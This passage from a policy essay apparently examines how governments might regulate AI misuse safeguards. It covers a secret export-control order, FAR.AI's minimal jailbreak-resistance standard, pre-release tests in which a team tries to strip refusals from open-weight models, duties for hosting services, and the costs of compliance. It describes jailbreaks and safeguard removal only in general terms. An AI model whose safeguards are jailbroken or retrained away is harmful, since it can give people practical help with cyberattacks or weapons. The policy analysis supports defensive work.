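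Their last question is who can challenge the decision and repair the system. They want identifiable people with the information, time and authority to do so, not just someone who approves each step. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed it beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau handles export controls, told Congress that the law required no such review. Secrecy and speed can be reasonable in an emergency, but they leave a lawsuit as one of the few ways to correct a mistake.

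The department could use the powers it claims to write a clearer rule. Mayer Brown suggests the department could identify which technical features of a model cause concern and publish them as an export control. Developers would then know the threshold before launching a model. But the rule would still address only capability unless it also stated how well safeguards had to work.

### A minimum standard and duties for hosts

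FAR.AI has drafted a standard that comes close to setting a required level of resistance for safeguards. Under its Minimal Standard, Version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed types reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The listed types are those FAR.AI used for its leaderboard.

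The standard is deliberately limited to showing when safeguards are inadequate. *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that meeting it doesn't guarantee a secure model, because it leaves out some jailbreak methods and kinds of harm. If a model fails, attackers can get through in ways that better engineering could prevent, since several companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. A regulator could therefore use the standard to identify negligent developers, but not to certify safe ones.

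A law would need more precise wording than "reasonable", "readily discoverable" and "reliably", which leave room for argument, although FAR.AI's tests include some numbers, such as the 75 per cent success rate at which it calls a jailbreak universal. The standard also doesn't yet cover attacks that adapt to a model's replies, but FAR.AI plans to add them in later versions.

The techniques on the list all change what someone sends to the model. An open-weight model could in principle resist them all and still lose its refusals after a few minutes of retraining. A standard for open-weight models therefore needs a separate test in which the developer, or preferably an outside team, tries to remove the safeguards before release and publishes the result. The team should measure separately whether the altered model answers dangerous requests and whether it is capable of giving dangerous help. If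 the safeguards are easy to remove and the resulting model is dangerous, the developer could limit access to a small group or keep the weights private.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it has little control over their use, but other companies may have some. The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more, so few people can run one at home. Many will rent computers or use a company that runs the model for them. Lawmakers could require the companies providing these services to check customers who run models at large scale without safeguards, keep records and close accounts after misuse. Websites that distribute models could reject copies whose makers advertise that they have removed the model's refusals.

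These duties would restore some of the safeguards lost when a developer publishes the weights. They would make each use harder, because every customer would need a verified account. They wouldn't affect people who have enough computers of their own or who use a host in a country without such a law. Smaller models also keep improving, so the share of dangerous abilities that needs a large host will probably shrink.

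### Whether a higher cost is enough

People who agree that safeguards can be broken still disagree about what to do, and much of the disagreement is about facts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right, imperfect safeguards can be good enough for many kinds of misuse. The safeguards reduce the number of attacks and delay the rest, while software repairs, email scanners and better fraud checks limit the damage.

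This argument depends on defenders adapting about as fast as attackers. Large organisations adopt new tools slowly, and so do many criminal groups. Whether a delay of a few months is enough depends on how quickly hospitals and other likely targets install fixes. Researchers can measure that, so evidence could partly settle the question.

The case for resilience is weaker if a single success could kill millions of people. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a pandemic weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent a year. Anyone who believes someone who got through would have a good chance of causing a pandemic can't accept the safeguard, even though it stops 99.9 per cent of attempts.

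Opponents of release and their critics often disagree about that last step. The example implies about one pandemic every ten years if a person with the model's help has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding, but one every million years if the chance is 1 in a million because nearly everyone fails at the laboratory work. Nobody knows what the chance is. Critics of release restrictions also ask how much of the help the attacker could have got elsewhere.

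In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and that, given the uncertainty, governments need to set clear triggers for action before a crisis. A trigger might be a test result showing that novices with a model complete a difficult laboratory task much more often than novices without one. Companies would then know what stops a release, and officials wouldn't have to invent a legal basis for acting within days, as the Commerce Department seems to have done in June.

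In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Outsiders can check such a promise only if the company states which test the filters must pass.

Even if a company never releases a model, someone could steal the weights or an insider could misuse them. Anyone who considers even one failure intolerable therefore has a reason to oppose developing the model at all. The usual reply is that a competitor would build something similar, so one company's restraint would only delay the danger. That depends on how many competitors are close behind and whether governments could persuade or force them to stop too.

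Others worry more about the restrictions than about misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. They acknowledge that neither figure measures open-weight AI, but open models probably bring some of the same benefits. Researchers can inspect them, and companies can adapt them without sending private data to a provider.

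Rules can also favour large companies because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. Under the sample clause, a test costs $90,000, so four tests a year in each of five fields would cost $1.8 million. That is 36 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 million, but about 0.02 per cent for one that takes in $10 billion.

Secret rules make this worse. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for government review of the most capable models before release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, writes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that even companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit their models,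 and that some feared customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have government approval. Publishing the framework would remove some of that uncertainty without weakening the review.

These objections depend on how much danger a restriction prevents. If an equally capable model is already available, restricting another one has the same drawbacks but prevents little misuse. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) makes this argument about the June order, saying it was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The argument is weaker for the first model to reach a new level of capability, because nobody can yet get the same help from another one.

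Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers open a model in stages, as they gather credible evidence that they can manage its risks. A small company with a modest model could then publish its weights after a cheap test, while any developer with a highly capable model would have to do much more. This would spare most small companies the $1.8 million, but not one that trains an unusually capable model, because an attacker who downloads the weights gets the same help whatever the developer's size.
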